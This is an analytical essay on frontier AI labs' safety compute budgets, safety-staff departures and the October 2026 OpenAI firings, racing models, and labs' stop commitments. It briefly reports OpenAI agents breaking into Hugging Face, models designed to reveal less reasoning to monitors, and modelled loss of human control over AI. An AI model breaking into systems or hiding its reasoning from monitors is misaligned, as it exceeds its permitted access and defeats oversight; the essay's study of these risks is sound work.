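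A later investigation by the New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on the developer site daily.dev. The summary does not make clear what this is a share of. If it is a share of all OpenAI's computing power by 2024, some of the shortfall comes from growth in that total, since the company had promised a fifth of a smaller amount. But growth would not explain why the leaders refused requests.

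In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both resigned. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI (quoted in Fortune, 2024). On 17 May Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than eleven months into its four-year plan, and would fold its work into the company's wider research.

OpenAI kept doing safety research, and says it did much more of it in 2026. Spreading safety researchers across a company can make sense, because they then work beside the people who build the models. But once the team was gone, outsiders had no separate group whose resources they could compare with the promise.

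The episode is good evidence that a lab can break a public promise about resources and suffer little for it, but much weaker evidence of how much safety research was lost. Leike and Sutskever thought the work needed the computing power, but nobody can know what the team would have discovered with it.

### How much would be enough

Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of AI research budgets, more than five times Anthropic's 6%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a budget includes salaries as well as computing power, and the third also covers ethical use. But even if Anthropic's cautious method missed half of the computing power that its safety work used, the true share would be only 12%. A third of Anthropic's training, research and internal computing in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $2 billion, instead of roughly $360 million.

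The third has no cost estimate behind it, so a lab that spends less does not necessarily spend too little. Some people compare AI with other industries instead. *We have no science of safe AI*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, contrasts AI with drugs and nuclear power, where spending on safety often exceeds spending on performance.

That comparison is less helpful than it seems. Clinical trials usually test both whether a drug works and whether it is safe, so their costs are also hard to split into safety and other spending. More importantly, drug companies and reactor builders know which tests to pay for. CFG itself emphasises that AI has no established science of safety. Until it does, a lab that increased its safety budget fivefold would have to spend much of the money finding out what is worth funding.

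There are economic reasons to expect a lab to spend too little on safety research, even if the right amount is unknown. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, attributes the shortfall partly to spillovers. If a lab spends $50 million on a way to detect deception in its models and publishes the result, every rival can use it for almost nothing, so the lab gets only part of the benefit it paid for. Safety research also has large up-front costs that don't depend on how many models the lab later sells, and a lab racing for market share would rather spend on what wins customers.

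The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged public trust in the whole nuclear industry, not only in the plant's owner. A similar accident at one AI lab would hurt every lab's reputation, so each lab has too little reason to pay for preventing it.

These incentives encourage some kinds of safety work more than others. A lab loses sales if its model deletes customers' files, so it will pay to prevent that. Trout expects the market to be weakest at preventing catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product, and he proposes making AI developers insure against such catastrophes. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the study, and his claim about where the market is weakest does not depend on his insurance proposal.

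If spillovers are the main problem, a government might correct it without any power over the labs by paying for safety research and publishing the results, as governments do for much basic science. That would help more with methods that researchers can develop on public models than with problems that first appear in a lab's unreleased models, because the lab decides who can study those.

Anthropic expects its measurements, including how it allocates computing power, to shift if labs coordinate to slow frontier development. This somewhat supports the view that competition affects how much safety research a lab does, although the company would also have to change its plans for many other reasons.

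### Where more computing power would come from

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out what extra safety research would achieve and where the computing power for it should come from. The model starts with a lab that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan assumes these shares, though 5% is close to the 4% that Anthropic's figures suggest.

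The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At the starting shares, which Gan calls full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The lab's total computing power doubles every six months, and by the end, better models make research ten times as fast with the same computing power.

Research has diminishing returns. Its pace is

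pace = φ × √(xK)

where K is the lab's total computing power, x is the share that capability research gets, and φ is how productive research is with the current model. Cutting x from 50% to 40% multiplies the pace by √0.8, or 0.89, so research slows by about 11%. Halving x slows it by about 29%. Even then the takeoff period lasts only 4.1 months longer, because K keeps growing and the slower lab does its later research with more machines.

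Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting share needs no computing power of its own, because the lab would learn some things anyway, for example by studying models already in use. The other half also has diminishing returns. With a safety share of s, learning is faster than at the starting share by a factor of

½ + ½√(s/5%)

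Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% speeds it up by 36%.

The danger in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of it depends on time, because the longer a lab runs an AI of a given capability, the more chances the AI has to escape control. The rest comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the lab makes it. Safety knowledge reduces both parts in the same proportion. Gan adds up the danger over the takeoff period to get a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, this probability is 75%.

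A lab can get more computing power for safety research by taking it from customers or from capability research. If it takes the computing power from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it takes it from capability research, customers keep their share during the takeoff period, and safety researchers have more time to learn before each new capability arrives. However, the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models.

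Gan compares taking computing power from capability research with taking it from customers, measuring how much danger each removes per unit of service customers lose. At his point of comparison, taking it from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking the same amount from customers. The extra time for learning outweighs the longer exposure. Whether the reduction in danger is worth the delay depends on what happens when the takeoff period ends.

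At that point the lab no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its computing power. If all of that can go to customers at once, their share rises from 45% to 95%. They then lose a great deal with every month of delay, so less is lost overall if they give up computing power during the takeoff period. If none of it can go to customers, perhaps because the lab built the machines for training, their share stays at 45% and they lose little by waiting. Capability research should then give up some of its share instead. Taking computing power from customers is the better choice if they could use more than 63.5% of the lab's total after the takeoff period, and taking it from capability research is better if they could use less.

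In Gan's main results, customers can lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The table shows what this loss achieves when customers provide all the extra computing power, and what larger losses would achieve.

| Safety research | Services customers lose | Modelled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | none | 75% |
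| 14.8% throughout | 11.5% | 58% |
| Same loss, most of the safety research early | 11.5% | 51% |
| Larger loss, best timing | 34.5% | 36% |
| Still larger loss, best timing | 69.1% | 30% |

Doing more of the safety research early improves the result by seven percentage points with no added loss to customers, because a discovery in the second month reduces the danger in every later month, while one in the seventeenth helps only in the last few weeks. In the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of the lab's computing power and falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint.

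Early safety research also takes less away from customers, because the lab has fewer machines then and the models are less useful. But this depends on Gan's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of the machines, not their number. If more machines help safety research as much as they help customers, the growth in machines is no reason to do the research early, although the longer-lasting protection still is.

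Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, and the same loss of services reduced it to 14%. In both cases safety research removes roughly half of the total danger, H, although the fall from 75% to 51% is much larger in percentage points.

At the 11.5% loss, letting the lab slow capability research as well improves the best schedule by less than one percentage point. This option matters more when customers have already given up a lot. At the largest loss in the table, it lowers the probability from 30% to 21%, even if customers could use all the freed computing power afterwards. Each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last, so at some point it is better to take chips from capability research.

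Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the computing power for more safety research from capability research rather than from customers. The smaller the share of computing power a lab gives to customers, the less it gains from using another chip for capability research. Once research takes more than 64%, the lab gives up less by taking chips from capability research than from customers, however much computing power customers could use later. According to the S-1, at least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs go to something other than serving paying customers, but that includes free users and internal use. Tom's Hardware subtracts its highest estimate for free users and arrives at 66%, which still includes employees' everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's true research share could well be under 64%, in which case the choice would depend on how much computing power customers could use after the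 takeoff period.

### How far to trust the model

Gan's probabilities of catastrophe are judgments he put into the model. He took the 75%, and the reduction to 40% under stricter safety rules, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. He treated those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause produced the same reduction. The model therefore estimates what more safety research would achieve if it worked about that well, but can't establish that it does.

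The results change a great deal if it works less well. Gan tested this with a steady safety share of 14.5%.

| Productivity of safety research | Probability at full speed | With 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| One and a half times the main assumption | 51% | 31% |
| Main assumption | 75% | 58% |
| Half | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter | 98% | 97% |

The probability at full speed changes too, because the lab's existing safety research is also less effective. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumed, nearly tripling its share makes almost no difference. The lab would then need better ideas, or much more time, before extra computing power helped.

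Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. That would require estimating how much danger a particular piece of safety research removes, and no unit exists for measuring this. The complaint that labs underfund safety research therefore depends on a judgment about how productive the research would be, so reasonable people can agree about the 6% and still disagree about whether it is too little.

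Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, because a very capable AI still under human control could help make its successors safe. In a version where the danger continues at full strength, the probability of catastrophe is above 99% with or without the extra safety research. The choice between customers and research also depends on the value placed on what customers lose, which Gan acknowledges is assumed rather than estimated.

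The model includes only one lab. Rivals appear only as a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and they do not react when the lab slows down. The lab has no interests of its own and does what a regulator tells it to do.

That regulator can see how the lab divides its computing power between safety research and capability research. In practice, counting chips is much easier than telling which kind of research they are used for, because the two overlap. Gan found that the regulator benefits more from knowing whether safety research also speeds up capabilities than from knowing whether it is unproductive, because faster capabilities change how much delay and lost service a rule causes.

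Anthropic's 6% figure depends heavily on who classifies the work. Gan notes that the company relied on best-effort labels, and it counted work split evenly between safety and capabilities as capability research. A lab required to give safety a minimum share of its computing power would have a strong incentive to count such work as safety research instead, and could comply without reallocating any computing power.

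## Departures and dismissals of safety staff

A lab needs skilled people to use the computing power it gives to safety research, and the second premise includes the claim that labs lose those people. In May 2024 Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Two of them, Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, said publicly that they had quit over safety. OpenAI had reportedly fired two others for allegedly leaking information. The other four included a policy researcher and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

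A single count of departures hides the differences between protest resignations, moves to other employers, team closures and dismissals. A resignation in protest shows that someone with inside knowledge holds a belief strongly enough to give up a well-paid job, but not that the belief is right. When a researcher moves to another lab or an outside group, the new employer gains the capacity that the first lab loses. A lab may close a team without losing any researchers, because its members often continue their work under other managers, though safety may lose a senior advocate or a protected budget. A dismissal can show what a lab refuses to tolerate, but only if outsiders know the real reason for it.

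### OpenAI from 2024

Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, wrote after resigning that OpenAI should spend "much more of our bandwidth" preparing for the next generations of models. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that they would accept later releases if it took longer to meet their safety bar, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

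In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people. He estimated that only about 16 were left, and he thought the others had been "individually giving up" rather than acting together.

At 15% annual turnover, a group of 30 would lose four or five people in a year, and at 30% it would lose nine. So ordinary turnover probably does not explain the loss of 14, if Kokotajlo's figures are right. But he had left OpenAI four months earlier, so he did not see the latest departures from the inside, and he did not know everyone's reasons. His estimate also covers only the original 30. If OpenAI hired 14 replacements, it had as many safety researchers as before, but the group was less experienced.

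Some of the 14 continued safety research elsewhere. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* describes how Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took safety jobs at Anthropic, and how Sutskever founded a company to develop safe superintelligence. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months before joining another start-up.

OpenAI also closed two smaller teams. In October 2024 it closed AGI Readiness, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left at the same time, partly to publish more freely, and wrote that no frontier lab was ready. In February 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a team of a few people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Neither team mainly did technical safety research, so their closure is weak evidence about OpenAI's capacity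 for it. But Brundage's team was responsible for telling the company's leaders things they might not want to hear.

The changes to the Preparedness team matter more, because that team tested whether models could help cause catastrophes. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning. By April 2025 his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also stepped down and joined a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI announced neither change publicly. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work and that a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, handled governance. Two changes of leadership in less than a year would disrupt most teams, and it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a task that several teams share, though OpenAI may have had as many testers as before.

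### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). One of them was Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards. In his letter, he warned of several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had seen, at Anthropic and elsewhere, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not identify a decision that the company had got wrong, so outsiders cannot tell from the letter what Anthropic should have done differently.

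Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted far more attention. He announced it on 9 September 2026 in a post on X that spread widely, citing the risk of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that he thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. In November he pledged to donate his shares in the company (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), which makes it harder to accuse him of acting for money.

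METR's report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shocked Coxon days before he resigned. Because part of what alarmed him happened at another lab, his departure is better evidence about the industry than about Anthropic's own safety work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger's reply may be more informative than the resignation, because he knew the company's alignment research well and had good reason to defend his employer.

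Zarkesh, another former Anthropic researcher, had a different complaint. He left at about the same time as Coxon and published a letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reports that he was no longer convinced that Anthropic made the world better. He thought it distrusted its competitors too much, especially OpenAI, and that this encouraged it to keep advancing capabilities. But he praised its research and the sacrifices it had made for safety. His departure would count as a protest resignation, although he did not accuse Anthropic of neglecting safety research.

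In September 2026, within a week of Coxon's post, two safety researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they had left. Bilal Chughtai wanted to help more people work on catastrophic risks. Josh Engels had moved to METR three weeks before the announcement, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Engels said he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reported that he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether existing safeguards are adequate. He was still doing safety research, although METR can study an unreleased model only if the lab allows it.

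Google also moved a team of about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team would become less independent and worse at identifying risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear about access. These fears are predictions, and the reorganisation moved jobs instead of cutting them. The fears would be justified if the team saw new models later than before, or if its objections stopped delaying releases.

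In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products. They now worked alongside the people building the products, but nobody was left whose main job was to check those products from outside the product teams.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring before they joined the company. Wang co-authored the paper and, according to a letter the three later published, coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety can catch up.

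The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, employees of several labs discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for labs to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt the proposal.

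Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak objected that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

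On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

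By their own accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

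According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

OpenAI published its account on 9 October. In the note, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, it accused the three of violating clear policies on sensitive information and of a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It denied that the firings were linked to their safety concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later called this a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over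 Signal chats*, but gave no details. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

The day before OpenAI's note, the three had published a letter to board members and three safety and advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its researchers keep talking openly with the rest of the field, set clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, and keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors.

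OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI's actions are better evidence. By late November it had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluator, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. That counts against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon the promise.

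No public evidence shows that any of the three leaked anything, or that OpenAI fired them for their views. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, suspects a pretext, because the stated reasons were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. There could be a more innocent explanation, since the leak inquiry examined all three at once and may have found that each broke a different rule. That would not explain why Korbak got no written reason. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, but Balesni had invited the company to write to the three directly, which it could have done without disclosing anything publicly.

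Both accounts could be partly true. A company looking for a leak is likely to start with the people who talk most to outsiders, and at OpenAI these included the researchers working with its outside investigators. A model's design can also be both a trade secret and a safety concern. Whether Astra writes down its reasoning would be useful for a rival to know, but it also determines how well anyone can monitor Astra. Anthropic guards information about model architectures too. It agreed to give METR staff access close to an employee's, but excluded this information for fear of leaks.

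In April 2024, OpenAI had already fired two researchers over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*: Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo on the company's weak protection against espionage, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. The mere possibility that OpenAI punishes dissent may deter employees from raising concerns, although two disputed episodes do not prove that it does.

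### What staff can tell outsiders

Much of what outsiders know about safety work inside labs comes from current and former employees, whose contracts limit what they can reveal. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, its exit papers allowed it to cancel shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement term, a promise not to criticise the company. He said that he gave up his shares so that he could criticise OpenAI later. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said that it would not take anyone's earned shares, and it released former staff from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

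Exit agreements that bar departing staff from criticizing a lab make it look better than it is. If ten researchers leave and six of them sign, outsiders may assume those six are silent because they have no complaints.

Labs still use confidentiality agreements, under which a former employee can say that a lab is reckless but can't reveal the unpublished test result that led her to think so. This helps explain why public resignations tend to contain strong opinions but few checkable facts. Kokotajlo said that researchers who stayed at OpenAI also faced limits, because its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish about the risks of AGI.

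In June 2024 a group of current and former AI lab employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted labs to stop using contracts to prevent risk-related criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.

Whistleblower laws meet part of this request. Traditional ones mostly protect employees who report that an employer has broken the law, so they help little when a dangerous practice is legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company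 who have authority over them or can investigate the problem. The Act's protection does not extend to reports made to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

If an employee shows in a lawsuit that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway, which could force it to justify its reasons in detail. The three OpenAI researchers would first have to show that their warnings to managers or board members met the law's definition of a report. Their conversations with Greenblatt would probably not count.

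Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm it publicly. Still, the fear would be reasonable while OpenAI has not explained what the three did wrong. It would also weaken embedded evaluation, because an evaluator inside a lab can read millions of records but needs employees to point out the worrying ones.

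### What turnover shows about capacity

Judging whether a lab is losing capacity requires knowing how many people resigned publicly, how many left quietly, how many joined, and how many would normally have left. In August, The Week's *Google: An exodus of AI talent* (2026) described people leaving Google's AI work in general, so some of its safety researchers might have left regardless of their views on safety. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and one or two departures reveal almost nothing about the size of its safety teams. Only OpenAI's losses in 2024 look too large for ordinary turnover, but nobody has published how many people it hired.

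Resignations are also a poor measure of how worried staff are. Wang estimated that she and the 1,385 other people who signed the summer's petition for pacing made up about 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. Most of them presumably kept their jobs. Some may think they can do more good inside a lab, and others may not want to give up their pay. A lack of resignations can even be a bad sign, because a lab that employs few safety researchers has few to lose.

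The number of departures matters less if the people who leave are hard to replace. Much of what an experienced researcher knows is not written down, such as which strange results in an earlier training run were software faults and which were early signs of deception. A capable new employee might take months to learn this, and the lab may release another model in that time. Korbak and Balesni were experts on monitoring models' reasoning, and OpenAI lost them just as its newest model was becoming harder to monitor.

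But departing researchers can strengthen the groups that check the labs. METR employs only about 30 people, so Engels's move there from Google DeepMind probably helps METR proportionally more than it hurts Google DeepMind. Greenblatt also joined METR, but from Redwood, so that move did not add to the number of people working outside the labs.

Departures can also put pressure on companies. Wiblin argues that labs respond to criticism partly because they fear that safety-minded staff will leave and be hard to replace. Within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly endorsed pacing, though the Hugging Face break-in and the July petition had already pushed them in that direction, so the resignation's effect is hard to judge. If Wiblin is right, a lab has more to fear from a few respected researchers leaving publicly than from many leaving quietly, even though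 the quiet departures could do more damage to its safety research. Outsiders would also be less likely to hear about them.

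## Competition and the labs' own promises to stop

A lab that waits until it can monitor its models properly has to do so while its rivals carry on. The third premise is that this keeps any one lab from correcting the problem alone. Gan's model of safety research included only one lab, so it could not test that claim. The usual argument for the premise compares what two labs gain by racing and by slowing down.

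### The race argument

Suppose that labs A and B compete for a market worth 100 (all numbers here are invented). If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one slows down, it gets 10 and the other gets 90. A disaster would destroy the whole market. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both labs slow down, 30% if only one does, and 50% if neither does.

The table multiplies each lab's share by the chance of avoiding a disaster. A's result comes first in each cell.

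| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 45, 45 | 7, 63 |
| A continues | 63, 7 | 25, 25 |

If B slows down, A gets 63 by continuing and 45 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 25 by continuing and 7 by slowing down. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both labs continue and get 25 each, although each would get 45 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

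The result assumes that the labs cannot make a binding agreement. A contract that fined any lab more than 18 for continuing would be enough to make stopping the better choice, because a lab gains 18 by continuing in either case. No such contract exists. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that labs accept a common limit on capability, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that his essay announced no agreement between companies.

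The argument also assumes that neither lab can see what the other is doing. Seeing would not help if the labs chose only once, since continuing is better whatever the other lab does, but they choose again with every new model. A can slow down for as long as B does, and return to full speed if it sees B break the arrangement. A lab that breaks it then gets 63 once and 25 in each later round, instead of 45 every time. Ignoring that a disaster would end the game, keeping to the arrangement is better if the chance of another round is always at least 47%. If a lab can hide its breach for one extra round, the chance must be at least 69%. A lab that expects the next model to decide the race has no later rounds to consider, so it has no reason to slow down.

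Being first must also be worth a great deal. If the lab in front got only 60 of the market, A would do better by slowing down whatever B did. If B slowed down, A would get 45 by slowing down and 42 by continuing. If B continued, A would get 28 by slowing down and 25 by continuing.

A less obvious assumption is that a lab loses only its market in a disaster. If A's leaders count a disaster as a further loss of 100, slowing down gives them 35 rather than 33 when B slows down, and −23 rather than −25 when B continues. So a lab whose leaders fear a disaster enough has a reason to slow down alone, provided that its own restraint makes one much less likely, which it would not if rivals would probably cause one anyway.

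### How careful a racing lab would be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

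A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards the others. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε if the team wins, which it does one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

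se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If that exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When µ is 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
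| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Danger rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, although extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the next team is close behind. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so at maximum enmity (1), a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

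This differs from the two-lab example, where seeing the rival helped, because those labs saw each other's conduct and could respond in the next round. Here the labs see each other's capability and race only once. Labs that publish how capable their models are without agreeing on anything may therefore make the race worse, but labs that have an agreement need some measure of capability to check that everyone is keeping it.

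### Promises made in advance

An if-then commitment is a lab's promise to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR itself in 2023 and counts twelve companies with such policies. These commitments appeal to labs because work can continue until a danger is close. A lab's rivals and the public also learn in advance what should make it stop.

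OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then have stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

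Competition has weakened some of these promises. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the safety standards for them. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

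The new rule closely resembles the behaviour of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, which takes precautions in proportion to its lead. The rule is reasonable if a pause by one lab would only let a less careful one take the lead. But it also makes Anthropic's promise weakest when several labs are close together, which is when the danger is greatest in the paper's model.

OpenAI had added its own clause about rivals in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to match the least careful lab, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If two labs had such clauses,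 each could lower its requirements in response to the other.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

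Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pauses in development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Outsiders therefore can't easily predict when a company will stop or tell whether it has broken its commitment. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

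The scores are low partly because of the comparison with much older industries. The study also scored written commitments, and a company may act better or worse than its policy. But the 54% is harder to dismiss, because each part of it comes from something an AI company has already promised.

The largest gap was in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score there was 20%, compared with 75% for the best practices combined. A lab gives up little competitive advantage by writing down who can veto a release or by having internal auditors check the decision, yet seven of the twelve labs scored zero on internal audit. So competition can't be the only reason the promises are weak.

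### The stops of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work between July and September 2026, although the simplest form of the race argument implies that no lab will stop while its rivals continue. As far as the public record shows, each company decided for itself when to start again.

| Date (2026) | What the lab did | Trigger | How long it lasted or what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
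| By 20 July | OpenAI paused staff access to a model trained for very long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed | OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures |
| July | OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face break-in | Work resumed case by case under tighter controls |
| July–August | OpenAI paused some training of models it meant to release | The break-in, and later the first evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
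| July–August | OpenAI put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold | The same | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
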